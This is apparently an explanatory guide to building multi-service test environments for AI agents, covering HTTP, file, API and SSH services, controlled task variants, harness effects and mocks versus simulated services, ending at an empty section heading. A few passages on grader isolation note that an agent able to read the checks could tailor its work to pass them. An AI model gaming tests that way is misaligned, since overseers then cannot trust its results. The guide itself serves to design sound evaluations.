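# Multi-service test environments for AI agents: building controlled variants over HTTP, files, APIs and SSH, and interpreting the results

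## What a multi-service test environment contains

A multi-service test environment is a small private network of programs in which an AI agent must use several of them to finish one task. A typical one contains an internal website, a folder of shared files, a programming interface to a database and a remote machine. A lot of office and operations work likewise involves several systems, with the instructions in one and the thing that needs changing in another. Researchers and developers use these environments to test whether an agent can complete such work. They can also run the agent in two versions of an environment that differ in a single property, to learn what makes it succeed or fail.

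### Agents, containers and graders

An agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps through tools, together with the program that runs it. The model only produces text, and the program, called the harness (or sometimes the scaffold), turns that text into actions. *Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing agent state, describes a loop in which the harness calls the model with the material gathered so far, interprets the output, runs the tools and adds their results to the material for the next call. The harness's design therefore determines which tools the model can use and how much of a long file reaches it. For this reason, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any test of "an agent" as a test of the harness and the model working together, so the score applies to one fixed pairing of the two, called a bundle.

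A service is a program in the environment that the agent reaches through an interface, such as web pages or a remote command line. Each service usually runs in a container, which is a group of processes with its own file system and network address, isolated from the rest of the machine. Containers start from a stored template called an image, so a tester can delete a container and start an identical one. Containers share the core of the host's operating system, whereas each virtual machine runs its own. *UI-CUBE* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate business software on a screen, used containers because they are lighter than virtual machines. They started in under 20 seconds, and a server with 16 GB of memory ran about 15 at once. Containers provided enough isolation for this benchmark because its tasks stayed inside applications.

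The environment state is everything stored in the services at a given moment, including files, records, settings and accounts. It affects a task's difficulty as much as the wording does. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *The Tool Decathlon* that a task is easier when a folder holds one file than when it holds ten, some useful and some irrelevant, even if the instruction is nearly the same.

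A trial is one complete attempt by one bundle, and the grader is the program or model that decides whether the trial succeeded. A grader should normally check the state the agent left behind and give little weight to its closing message. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

These environments grew out of benchmarks that mostly kept each task in one place. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight separate environments, including a database and a command line in an Ubuntu container. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) hosted its own shop, forum, code-hosting site and content-management system, and could reset them all to a fixed state. Some of its 812 tasks crossed sites. The best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, while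 people completed 78.24%. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) then combined a workspace that had a terminal with four self-hosted office services. Terminal-Bench tasks take place on the command line, and the version described in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) has 89 of them. The containerised suites of 2025 and 2026 are broader. Li and colleagues covered 32 applications, *SREGym* (2026) has agents deal with failures in cloud applications made of many services, and *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) added controlled web services to a real desktop. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) hosts 20 web applications, and the two best bundles each completed 62.3% of its 300 tasks.

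### The warehouse

The example throughout is an invented warehouse company. Every night a job on its batch host, a machine that runs scheduled programs, fetches the day's orders, multiplies the quantities by the prices in a price list and produces an invoice total. Last night's total was €48,200, but it should have been €51,750. The program is sound, but one line of its settings names an old price list.

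| Service | Interface | Contents | What the agent needs from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki | HTTP pages, after a login | Company procedures, including a pricing page | The start date of the current price list, 1 September 2026 |
| File share | Files in a folder that the agent can read | 20 price lists, `pl-01.csv` to `pl-20.csv`, numbered in no order of date | The name of the list with that start date, `pl-07.csv` |
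| Batch host | SSH | The invoice job, its settings file and a token for the orders API | The line `price_list = pl-13.csv` to correct, the new total and the token |
| Orders API | HTTP requests with a token | Last night's 120 orders and the recorded total | A place to post the new total |

In the baseline task, the agent learns from its instruction that last night's invoice total is wrong and that it should correct the job, rerun it and post the new total to the orders API. The instruction also includes the addresses of the four services, a login for the wiki and the location of an SSH key, but it does not mention price lists. An agent that picks the newest list, `pl-16.csv`, fails because the company withdrew that list before its start date of 15 September, and only the wiki records the withdrawal.

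### What the agent must do at each interface

The agent browses the wiki like any website, requesting addresses and following links or filling in the search form until it reaches the pricing page. HTTP, the protocol of the web, does not link one request to the next, so after a login the server issues a cookie, a short string that the browser returns with every later request. The requests linked by this cookie form a session. A browser tool handles the cookie automatically, but an agent that fetches pages with a command-line program has to save the cookie and send it back. When a session expires, many sites redirect to a login page that loads with a success code, so an agent that checks only the status code can mistake the login page for the answer.

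A page can also be given to the model in different forms. Zhou and colleagues could supply it as a screenshot, as its HTML, or as an accessibility tree, which is a compact outline of the page's elements with their roles and text. On the same site, an agent may do well with one form and badly with another.

To use a file, an agent needs its exact path, a way to read its format and permission to read or write it. The file names on the warehouse's share don't show which price list the agent needs, so it must open the lists one by one or search the first lines of all 20 with one command. Format errors are harder to notice than path errors, because a wrong path produces an error message, while a program that misreads a decimal comma produces a plausible wrong number. Read and write permissions are separate, and the warehouse agent can read the price lists but not change them.

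An API, or application programming interface, accepts structured requests from programs. No page offers a button to press, so the agent has to learn from the documentation which address to use, which fields to send and in what form. The orders API also requires a token, a string in the request that shows the caller's right to make it. It returns orders 50 at a time, so last night's 120 take three requests. An agent that checks the invoice against the first page alone gets too small a sum and no warning. Error codes matter because they call for different next steps:

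- 401 means that the token is missing or invalid.
- 403 means that the token is valid but does not allow this action.
- 422 usually means that the fields are wrong.
- 429 means that the caller should slow down.

A request to post a total may also time out after the server has stored it, so the agent should check whether the total is there before posting again.

Test builders try to preserve these details. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), agents read a simulated version of Zendesk, a customer-support system, that uses the same paths, parameters and pagination as the real one. Some environments also offer services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for presenting services to a model as named tools with typed arguments. *SREGym* provides MCP servers for most agents and raw endpoints for users who want to build their own tools.

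SSH (secure shell) opens an encrypted connection to a command line on another machine. The agent identifies itself with a private key, a file whose matching public key is already on the host. New users and agents get stuck because the usual client program refuses a private key that other users can read and, on first connection, prompts them to confirm the host's identity. A harness that cannot answer this prompt may be left waiting.

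Once connected, the agent has to keep track of what persists between commands. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a harness with both common designs: a shell tool that runs each command afresh, and a terminal tool that keeps one session open and accepts keystrokes. *Orchestral AI* (2026) gives an example of an open session, in which a change of directory in one call still holds in the next. Without an open session, an agent that moves to the job's folder in one call and tries to start the job there in the next gets an error. The harness's design causes this error, but a tester could easily mistake it for ignorance of the command line. Changes to the batch host, such as the corrected line or a deleted file, persist with either tool, and there is no undo.

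### One trial, from the first container to the score

A trial begins with a configuration file that lists the services, the image for each and the network between them. Inspect Cyber's *Evaluation Configuration*, the manual for a tool for building security tests, shows a minimal example with two services, one for the agent and one for the machine it attacks. The test program starts the containers and then loads their contents. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) first restores a clean baseline, then loads the task's data, and finally arranges the applications that the agent will find open. Inspect Cyber copies files in after the containers' start-up commands and before the setup script, so the start-up commands cannot use those files.

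For the warehouse, the setup creates the wiki pages, writes the 20 price lists, loads the 120 orders and runs the job once with the old list, which puts the wrong total on record. It should then check that every service responds. If the wiki is still starting when the agent first calls it, the agent may fail for a reason unrelated to its ability. *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025), a dissertation that extends TheAgentCompany to finance, used scripts with such health checks.

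The harness then passes the instruction to the model and starts the loop. A successful agent might log in to the wiki, read the pricing page and search the share for the start date. It would then connect to the batch host, replace `pl-13.csv` with `pl-07.csv`, rerun the job, read €51,750 from the output, find the token and post the total. The agent should not be able to reach the test's own code at any point. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes one arrangement in which the agent and the environment server run in separate containers. The agent sends its actions as structured text over HTTP and has no direct access to the task's implementation.

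The trial ends when the agent declares that it has finished or reaches a limit on time or steps. Grading starts only after that. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark for debugging distributed systems, grades in a fresh container and adds the grader's files to it only after the agent has stopped, so the agent cannot read the checks and tailor its work to them. The warehouse grader reads the settings line, the record of the job's latest run and the total stored behind the API, and passes the trial only if all three are correct. The test program then saves the results and discards the containers.

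The same grader should also pass a reference solution, which is a script that solves the task using only what the agent is given. Every Terminal-Bench task includes one, along with the instruction, the container and the tests.

### Why crossing services is a test of its own

An agent may handle all four interfaces well and still fail the warehouse task, because the answer from each service is the input to another. The agent has to carry the start date from the wiki to the share, but the pricing page has "1 September 2026" and the price list has `2026-09-01`, so a search for the wiki's wording finds nothing. It also has to copy the file name from the share into the settings, and the new total and the token from the batch host to the API. With the token, it must also keep track of which credential belongs to which service. All of these values have to remain in the model's context, exact to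 the character, while pages of other output arrive. A harness that shortens old output to save space can delete a string that the agent needs next.

Shen and colleagues saw agents lose copied information when moving between applications, or forget which file it was meant for. Milsom found that finding files, respecting paths and delivering the output limited performance more than arithmetic did, though this result comes mainly from one agent configuration and only 12 task pairs.

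Kerboua and colleagues report the clearest figures. Claude Code completed 65.7% of tasks that stayed on one site and 55.2% of tasks that crossed sites, while Codex completed 67.2% and 52.1%. The gap could reflect the difficulty of carrying information between sites, but the two groups contain different tasks, and those that cross sites may simply have more steps. An agent that completes each stage 95% of the time, independently, completes four stages in a row only 81% of the time, even if carrying information between them is easy. To tell these explanations apart, a tester needs two variants of the same task that differ only in what the agent has to carry.

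## Deciding what should differ between variants

Variants are versions of the same task and environment that are meant to differ in one property, called the factor. For example, the agent might have to read the name of the price list from a shared folder in one variant and from a remote machine over SSH in the other. If everything else stays the same, comparing the two shows how much less often the agent succeeds when it has to use the remote machine. A broader question such as "Is the agent good with SSH?" is too vague to test directly, because an agent that fails an SSH task may have mishandled the connection or made a mistake it would have made anywhere.

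### The quantity to measure

Suppose a tester has *n* tasks and builds each one in variant 1 and variant 2. For a fixed bundle, let *p*(*t*, *v*) be the probability that a trial of task *t* in variant *v* succeeds. The effect of the factor is the average difference over the tasks:

Δ = (1/*n*) × Σ [*p*(*t*, 2) − *p*(*t*, 1)]

If a bundle succeeds 80% of the time with the shared folder and 65% of the time over SSH, Δ is −15 percentage points. A task that is hard for other reasons lowers both probabilities, so it does not create a difference by itself. The tester has to estimate the probabilities from repeated trials.

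Δ applies only to this bundle and this kind of task. It can also hide opposite effects. A Δ of zero may mean that SSH made no difference, or that it helped on half the tasks and hurt equally on the rest, so it's worth looking at the differences task by task.

Some researchers report the loss as a share of the original success instead. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) added everyday hazards to tasks in nine simulated apps, such as a message from a friend that contradicts the user. With all the hazards present, GPT-6 Astra fell from 90.8% to 72.5% and Qwen3.5 122B from 33.1% to 14.2%. Both lost between 18 and 19 points, but this was 20% of GPT-6 Astra's original successes and 57% of Qwen's. The difference in points is the number of extra failures to expect per 100 tasks, while the share is the fraction of an agent's earlier successes that it lost.

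### Factors that a tester can vary

Most questions about multi-service work concern one of six factors. Each tends to bring other changes with it.

| Factor | One variant | Another variant | What may change with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a needed fact sits | The wiki names the price list | A file on the batch host names it | The logins and the number of steps |
| How the environment presents an operation | The agent posts the total with an HTTP request | It uses a named MCP tool | The amount of documentation in view |
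| What the agent may do | It can only read the price lists | It can also overwrite them | A new route to the right total, by copying the right prices into `pl-13.csv` |
| How often services fail | The orders API answers every request | It rejects one request in ten | The time left after retries |
| How much state the agent must read | The share holds 20 price lists | It holds 200 | The number of lists with similar dates |
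| What the instructions say | They do not mention price lists | They say that the job uses an old one | The length of the instruction |

A factor can be much smaller than these. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), a paper on how models choose actions in agent loops, describes pairs of situations that differ only in the last thing the agent read. Some edits change the correct next action and others do not. If an agent changes its action after both kinds, it is reacting to the edit rather than to the text's meaning.

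Numeric factors, such as the failure rate, need more than two values, because testing only the two ends of a range can't show whether results rise and fall in between. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) varied one difficulty at a time with the others switched off, and found that accuracy often rose and fell again as the difficulty increased. It ran only five episodes at each value, so chance may explain part of this pattern.

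### Which accompanying changes belong to the factor

When the tester moves a fact to the batch host, the agent has to log in over SSH to read it. Whether this login counts as part of "SSH" depends on what they want to know.

A company considering moving its notices to a server wants to know how often the agent will fail after the move. The agent will always have to log in to the server, so the login is part of the factor being tested. A developer may instead want to know whether the agent can find things in a remote file system, in which case the login is a confound, an unintended difference that could also explain the result. The developer can remove the confound by opening the connection in advance or requiring the same login in both variants.

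The two choices can give very different answers. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time with the shared folder, 60% when it must log in over SSH, and 76% when the connection is already open. The company's Δ is −20 points and the developer's is −4. Both are correct, and together they suggest that the agent needs more help with logging in than with shell commands.

A change is generally part of the factor being tested if it would come with that factor wherever the tester wants to apply the result. It's best to write this decision down before the first trial, because afterwards the tester may be tempted to choose the definition of the factor that gives the more convenient result.

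The variant with the open connection also shows how to split a factor into parts. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, did this with failed tool calls. After a failure, a harness usually adds both the call and the error message to the model's context, and this made six small models more likely to repeat the call. To separate the two, Gumaan added a condition that replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and kept the rest of the context byte-identical. The presence of the call accounted for 83% of the effect, so the error message contributed little. The largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, so the finding may not hold for the far larger models in current agents, but the method works for any factor with separable parts.

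### The four warehouse variants

The four variants replace the baseline task's search for the price list with a short notice, "The current price list is pl-07.csv." They differ only in which service holds the notice.

| Variant | Service that names the price list | Place of the notice |
|---|---|---|
| H | Wiki, over HTTP | The pricing page |
| F | File share | `notice.txt`, beside the price lists |
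| A | Orders API | The reply to a request for `/notice` |
| S | Batch host, over SSH | `notice.txt`, in the job's folder |

In each variant, the other three services hold a filler notice in the same place: "The loading dock reopens on Tuesday." Both sentences have six words and 36 characters. The agent therefore finds the same amount of text in every service, and the presence of a notice does not reveal which service matters. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a paper on security agents, similarly compares a helpful message with an unhelpful placebo sent at the same moment, because any extra message might change what an agent does.

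The tester also has to remove the start date and the record of the withdrawn list from the wiki in all four variants. Otherwise an agent in variant S could ignore the notice and work out the answer from the wiki.

Logins can also create an unwanted difference between variants. The agent has to connect to the batch host in every variant to correct the job, but it needs the wiki login only to read the wiki, and it cannot request the API's notice until it has found the token on the batch host. This would make S the shortest route. All four variants therefore include the same instruction to read the notice on every service before changing anything, so an agent that follows it goes through the same logins each time.

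The success rate in S minus the success rate in H is then a measure of how much more or less often the agent completes the job when it gets the name through a remote shell instead of a web page. An agent may still stop reading once it has the name, so the tester should check the logs to see which notices it opened. A tester who wants to measure the full effect of each location can leave out the instruction and count the extra steps as part of the factor.

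### One factor at a time, every combination or a ladder

The simplest way to study several factors is to change one at a time from a common baseline. Lia and Dipta built a clean version of each task, a version with each suitable hazard alone and a version with all of them. Across 16 models, the losses from the four separate hazards add up to 67.3 points, but the loss with all the hazards together was only 38.2. Lia and Dipta suggest that the hazards often break the same tasks, and each task can fail only once. They also found that up to 18.9% of the failures they flagged in the combined version did not appear in any single-hazard version. They would have needed to test all 16 combinations of the four hazards to find out which ones interact.

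A full factorial design runs every combination. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *ClawsBench*, used one to test two kinds of help for office agents: documentation for the services' commands and a page of general working rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a harness called OpenClaw, had these success rates:

| | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Without documentation** | 0% | 58% |
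| **With documentation** | 58% | 56% |

The documentation adds 58 points when the agent has no rules and subtracts 2 when it has them. When the effect of one factor depends on another, this is called an interaction, and its size here is −2 − 58 = −60 points. Either kind of help seems to be enough to get the agent started, and the remaining tasks may be too hard for it even with both. A tester who began with both and removed one at a time would have concluded that neither mattered. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6 only with no help and with both kinds. Its success rate rose from 0% to 63%, but we cannot tell from these two results whether the documentation, the rules or the combination was responsible.

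Each on-off factor doubles the number of combinations in a full factorial design, so 12 factors require 4,096. *Propensity Inference* (2026) studied 12 factors in 11 environments by fitting a statistical model with a coefficient for each factor. This approach needs far fewer combinations, but any interaction between factors that the tester leaves out of the model can distort the coefficients.

A ladder is a series of variants in which each step adds to the one before. If a step adds lower permissions, more files and an unreliable API together, the ladder can show where an agent begins to fail, but not which change caused it. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) proposes a more careful ladder in which neighbouring steps differ in one factor. The order of the steps still matters. In the Sonnet figures above, adding documentation first would attribute 58 points to documentation and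 −2 to the rules, while adding the rules first would reverse the attribution. When two factors might interact, testing all four combinations in a factorial design is usually worth the extra trials.

### Whether a difference belongs to the model

So far the bundle has stayed fixed, but many published comparisons set one model's score against another's, often from different harnesses and environments. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* that such scores cannot identify the models' ability. If one model scores 70% in harness X and another scores 60% in harness Y, the first model may be 10 points better, or the models may be equal and harness X may raise scores by 10 points. More trials would make both scores more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

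Their examples show how the other parts of a test can affect a score. One harness gives the model about 200 words of standing instructions and another about 2,000. A strict harness rejects a tool call with a misplaced comma, while a tolerant one repairs it. They also ran the same agent on three web-research tasks. It answered all three correctly from saved pages but none from the live web, where it met an outdated search result, a site that blocked it and a changed search ranking. This shows that the environment alone can turn a success into a failure, though three chosen cases cannot show how common this is.

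Zhu and colleagues therefore want testers to compare models in one fixed harness and environment. They accept that this makes tests less realistic, and they exclude comparisons of finished products from this recommendation because the harness is part of what people buy.

The argument is sound for scores from different setups, but fixing the harness solves less of the problem than it seems to. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on the same 63 command-line tasks. Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 7.94 points (five tasks) in OpenHands but lost by 30.16 points (19 tasks) in PI, a leaner harness. With only one scored run per task, the OpenHands lead could be chance, but the PI gap is much larger. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) likewise found that changing the harness moved a single model's accuracy by as much as 28 points. A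 tester who uses one fixed harness learns which model does better in that harness, but the ranking may reverse in another.

A broader comparison runs every model in every harness, as *MedicalHarness* (2026) does to divide the variation in scores into the effects of the model, the harness, their interaction and repeated runs. A model's effect is its average score across all harnesses minus the overall average. By this measure, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5 by 13 points across the four harnesses in *Finding the Right Fit*, though a different set of harnesses would give a different lead. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) shows that when some combinations are missing, harnesses shared between benchmarks still make it possible to partly separate the effects, given some statistical assumptions.

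A tester can still measure Δ for one bundle despite the identification problem, because both variants use the same model and harness. If Claude Code does worse in S than in H, the tester can fairly attribute the difference to Claude Code with that model, but not to the model alone, since the harness may shorten remote output or start a new shell for every command. To find out whether the model is at fault, the tester has to run H and S with the same model in several harnesses and see whether the difference remains.

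## Choosing between real software, replicas, mocks and model-generated services

Before building variants H, F, A and S, the tester has to decide what will answer the agent at each address. The orders API could be the company's actual program, a short script that stores 120 orders, or a language model that makes up a plausible reply to each request. The choice affects how far the results apply to real work and how well the tester can keep the rest of the environment the same.

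Fidelity is the degree to which an environment behaves like the real system. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a task can run well in a simulator that still has low fidelity because its API behaves differently from the real one. Control is the tester's ability to repeat a trial from the same starting point and change only the factor being tested. Fidelity and control are usually hard to get together. A live service is realistic, but its owner can change it at any time, whereas a small imitation stays the same but lacks some of the real service's behavior.

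| Option | Fidelity | Repeatability | Resetting | Main cost | Freedom to change one thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live online service | Highest | Low, because the provider can change it | Undo the agent's changes in a test account | Fees, rate limits and accounts | Data in the account, and replies on their way to the agent |
| Self-hosted real software | High for that product and version | High, if the version and data are fixed | Restore a stored copy of the data | Memory and set-up time | Data and settings |
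| Replica | High for the requests that its builder checked | High | Reload the stored state | Programming and checking | Data, settings and interface |
| Hand-written mock | Limited to what its builder thought of | High | Restart the program | A little programming | Almost anything |
| Replies written by a language model | Plausible, but any reply may be wrong | Low, unless the tester stores the replies | Clear the log and stored state | A model call for each reply | Easy to request, hard to confine to one thing |

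### Live services

*C-World* (Xi, Liang et al., 2026) connected agents to 5,571 live tools from 276 MCP servers, covering 204 applications such as Gmail and GitHub. It used virtual accounts without personal information for services that required a login. It then checked every tool in three stages: whether the server offered it to that account, whether a correctly formed call ran, and whether the reply contained anything usable. The last check is necessary because some tools accept a call and return an error message as the result.

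The agents use each tool's original arguments and get its real replies. Xi and colleagues list the cost of calls, rate limits and instability as drawbacks. Instability is the most serious for a controlled comparison. If a provider changes its search results between the trials of variant H and those of variant S, the change will look like an effect of SSH. Alternating between the variants spreads such changes over both, but the tester still can't repeat the test next month under the same conditions. Resetting is also incomplete, since deleting a sent email from the test account doesn't remove it from the recipient's inbox.

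The tester can still change what reaches the agent. In C-World, a small program between the agent and the tools can alter calls and replies. In one example, it cut a reply of about 36,500 characters to 30,000. A tester could use this with a live service to study how reply length affects the agent, but not how a different page layout or permission system would.

### Self-hosted real software

TheAgentCompany runs its four office services on the tester's own machine, so a provider's changes don't affect them. The services are GitLab for code, OwnCloud for documents, Rocket.Chat for messages and Plane for project tracking, set up as they would be for a small software company. The 175 tasks cover software engineering, administration, finance and other office roles. All models run in the same harness, OpenHands, and the best in the original tests, Claude 3.5, completed 24% of the tasks.

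Milsom adapted this pattern to a wealth-management office by leaving out GitLab and adding EspoCRM, a system for client records. A single command starts all the servers from one configuration file, called a compose file, which gives each server the same address and port every time. The data is in named volumes, storage areas that remain when a container stops, and the tester can restore them from a stored copy in seconds.

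In normal use, however, Milsom does not restore them. TheAgentCompany resets its services by default, but Milsom switches this off to keep the chat history for later inspection. The dissertation also says the tracker's single ticket, "Analyze Q2 Metrics", is guaranteed to be open at the start, and one task requires the agent to update it. If an agent closes the ticket and nobody restores the volume, the next agent will find it closed and may get credit for work it did not do. Exporting the chat history before resetting everything would keep the record and avoid this problem.

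Self-hosting also limits the choice of product. Milsom ruled out Salesforce and two other commercial systems because they are not open source, then rejected SuiteCRM as too heavy and YetiForce as unstable in containers. EspoCRM is real software, but an agent's success with it is only indirect evidence that the agent could use Salesforce, which has different pages and a different API. A language model writes the simulated colleagues' chat replies, so the environment combines real servers with model-written content.

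Two variants that use the same services can still differ in more than the factor being tested. Milsom wrote each task with a brief instruction and with a detailed one that spelled out the sources, steps and output format. The agent generally did better with the detailed version. But in a task about trust beneficiaries, the detailed instruction also asks for an extra column and an explicit upload to OwnCloud, so the difference in results for that task reflects a change in the work as well as in the amount of guidance.

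### Replicas and mocks

When a company does not let others host its software, a tester can build a replica, a self-hosted copy that keeps the service's interface and stored state. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) does this for the parts of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar that its tasks use.

A mock is a smaller program that imitates a service's calls and replies. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) started with 15 mocks from an earlier benchmark, including email, a calendar, customer records and a stock list. Each is a small web server that loads prepared data at startup and keeps it in memory, so replacing the container resets everything. The container has no internet connection, and the server logs every call for the grader. With these mocks in place, Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated 1,040 task environments for $80, or about 8 cents each. All the experiments ran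 on one Mac.

If a task needs a service that is missing, ClawEnvKit has a language model write a mock of it once, before the test. Fixed code then produces the replies, so the same request to the same stored data gets the same answer, apart from the errors and delays that ClawEnvKit deliberately adds to a random quarter of calls.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their mocks leave out several features of real services:

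- sign-in flows
- rate limits that depend on the customer's subscription
- changes to an API from one version to the next
- replies that depend on outside events, such as a calendar with actual meetings

Each omission can hide a failure. If a mock of the orders API accepted any token, an agent that copied its token incorrectly would still succeed. If the mock returned all 120 orders at once, an agent that never asked for a second page would still get the right sum. An agent that uses an outdated field name may pass on a mock built from old documentation, then fail on the current service.

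### Are mocks good enough?

Despite these gaps, Li and colleagues argue that mocks are a sufficient proxy for real APIs, and they give three reasons.

The first is that the interface determines which skills the agent needs. If a mock has the same addresses, parameters and reply structure as the real service, the agent has to choose the same operation and fill in the same fields, whatever code runs behind them. The reasoning is sound, but ClawEnvKit's mocks don't fully meet the condition. The instructions for writing a new mock specify a simplified server with four to seven operations, all using POST requests. Even listing tasks in the to-do service uses POST, while real web APIs normally use GET for reading. The paper's example of an equivalent call is `POST /gmail/send`, but Google's Gmail API has a longer path and requires the whole message in an encoded form.

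Their second reason is that low scores come from real mistakes. They inspected all 52 trials in which an agent made at least ten calls and still scored below 0.4. The agent used a wrong parameter name in 43 of them, failed to retry after an added error in five, and made another mistake in four. The grader did not reject a valid alternative solution in any of the 52. This is good evidence about the grader, but it does not compare the mocks with real services. It also leaves out high scores, although the main worry about mocks is that agents will do well on them and then fail in real use. The 43 parameter errors are also ambiguous, because a simplified mock may reject a parameter name that the agent remembers from training and that the real API would accept.

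The third reason is that scores on the full set of 1,040 tasks and a smaller set of 104 differ by less than 2%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the mocks introduce no systematic bias, but both sets use the same mocks, so a bias would affect both. The published scores also contradict the 2% figure. MiniMax M2.5, for example, scored 43.6 on the full set and 51.4 on the smaller one.

Pysklo and colleagues take the opposing view, writing that mocked environments "can underspecify real enterprise API behavior". The omissions that Li and colleagues list support this, but the list does not show how often they change an agent's result. Measuring that would require running the same tasks on a mock and on the real service.

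The evidence for mocks therefore covers choosing an operation, filling in documented parameters, combining information from several services and retrying after a simple error. It does not cover signing in or adapting to a changed interface, which Li and colleagues consider outside the core skills they measure. Leaving these out is reasonable for their benchmark but would not be for the warehouse, where the agent has to sign in to the wiki and use the right token for the orders API.

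### Replies written by a language model

Writing mocks becomes slow when a test needs hundreds of operations. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a program called ToolSimulator for its environment of 914 tools in 30 services. In ToolSimulator, Claude Opus 4.8 writes the reply to each call and updates the state of the services.

*SynthTools* (2025) describes one such simulator. The model receives the tool's description and a stored record of the task's current state. It checks whether the call is complete and consistent with that record, then writes either an error message or a reply based on the record. C-World's simulated mode, the World Engine, gives the model a log of the session and a description of how services of that type usually respond, so a tester can add a service that does not exist yet by describing it.

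This flexibility makes a controlled comparison difficult. Suppose a language model simulates the orders API in variants H and S, and the agent requests the first page of orders in both. A conventional program would return the same 50 orders each time. The model might return 50 orders in H and 48 in S, or change a quantity, so an agent that checks the invoice against the orders would get a different sum.

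If such mistakes are equally common in both variants, they make the results noisier, and more trials will help. But a simulator that reads the session log may behave differently in each variant. In H the log shows that the agent found `pl-07.csv` on the wiki, and in S that it found the name over SSH. The model's input therefore differs by design, which can affect what it writes about the orders. More trials would not remove that bias. Making the model always choose the most likely next word would not remove it either, because the most likely word can depend on the log.

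*Firefly* (2026) records the outputs of real APIs and searches them when an agent makes a call. If the call means the same as a recorded one, the agent gets the stored output unchanged. If it differs in a small detail, such as asking for CSV instead of JSON, a language model adapts the stored output. For any other call, the agent gets an error. In the evaluation, 78.9% of the replies were byte-for-byte copies of real outputs. Of 5,270 model-written replies in JSON, 34 were malformed.

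With this method, an agent that takes a sensible approach nobody recorded gets an error that the real service would not have sent. If agents make unusual calls more often in one variant, these errors confound the comparison, so the tester should compare the share of exact copies in the two variants. Stored replies also work poorly for services that the agent changes. After the warehouse agent posts the new total, a recorded reply would still show the old one, €48,200.

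### How closely simulated services match real ones

Builders of simulated services have often checked that replies look plausible without comparing them with real ones. For *SynthTools*, people inspected some replies by hand and a language model judged thousands more. *EnvSimBench* (2026), which tests language models as simulators, criticises two earlier systems because they didn't define fidelity in a measurable way or compare it between models.

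To compare a simulated service directly with the real one, testers need real replies to the same calls. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) has a language-model judge compare the simulated and real replies on format, facts, consistency with earlier events and error handling. The judge allows "reasonable variance" in numbers that change in real time. Testers comparing two variants have to be stricter, because even a harmless change in a number could lead the agent to act differently.

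*MCP-Persona* (2026) compared code-built imitations of 14 tools from Lark, an office suite, with the originals on 50 recorded interactions, half successful and half failed. For each interaction, the researchers reconstructed the real service's state before the call and loaded it into the simulator, so that differences in data would not affect the replies. The imitations scored about three times as high as a baseline simulator on two measures of text similarity, mostly because they reproduced the server's own codes and formats while the baseline returned generic error messages. Similar text does not guarantee similar success rates, though, and 50 interactions with one product are a small sample.

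Xi and colleagues compared results instead of replies. They ran nine models on the same 50 tasks with live services and with the World Engine, and reported a Spearman correlation of 0.883 between the two rankings. This measure is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For *n* models without ties, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

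The published scores give the headline correlation of 0.883 (Σ*d*² = 14) only if the World Engine's ranking is compared with the live ranking after the first turn, before the harness starts to check the model's progress and correct it. The agreement is much weaker for complete tasks. With the overall live scores, the correlation falls to 0.60 (Σ*d*² = 48). GPT-5.2, for example, came third in the simulation but seventh in the overall live results.

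Even a perfect correlation would not show that a simulator is suitable for comparing variants. Suppose a bundle succeeds 80% of the time in H and 65% in S with real services, but 85% and 84% with simulated ones. Δ shrinks from −15 points to −1, yet the models could still rank the same if the simulator raises all their success rates similarly. Before relying on a simulator, a tester should also run some tasks in both variants on the real services and compare the two values of Δ.

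### What to use for the warehouse

The tester should use real software wherever the factor depends on a service's behaviour, and simplify only what could not affect the comparison. In the warehouse, the factor is which service holds the notice, so all four services matter. If three were real and the orders API were a bare mock, agents might do best in variant A only because the mock was easier to use than a real API.

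For the wiki, the best choice is real open-source wiki software in a container, because it includes the login, cookie, links and search form that account for much of the web interface's difficulty. A few fixed pages would be enough if the question did not involve logging in or searching.

The file share should be an ordinary folder with real files, because imitating one would take more work than creating it. But if a company's staff open shared files through a document server such as OwnCloud, the tester should run that server, because downloading a file through a web page is a different operation from reading it in a folder.

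The batch host should be a container with a normal Linux system and a real SSH server. An agent can type any command, and a mock would fail at the first command its builder had not foreseen. A language model could answer every command, but its later answers might not reflect an earlier edit to the settings file.

A company that has the orders API's software should run a copy with test data. If an outside provider owns the software, the tester should build a replica that checks the token, returns 50 orders at a time, sends the correct error codes and stores the posted total. The tester should then compare the replica's replies with those recorded from the real service, including failed calls, starting from the same data each time. The invented warehouse has no original to copy, so a small program with these behaviours can serve as its real API.

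## Configuring the HTTP, file, API and SSH services

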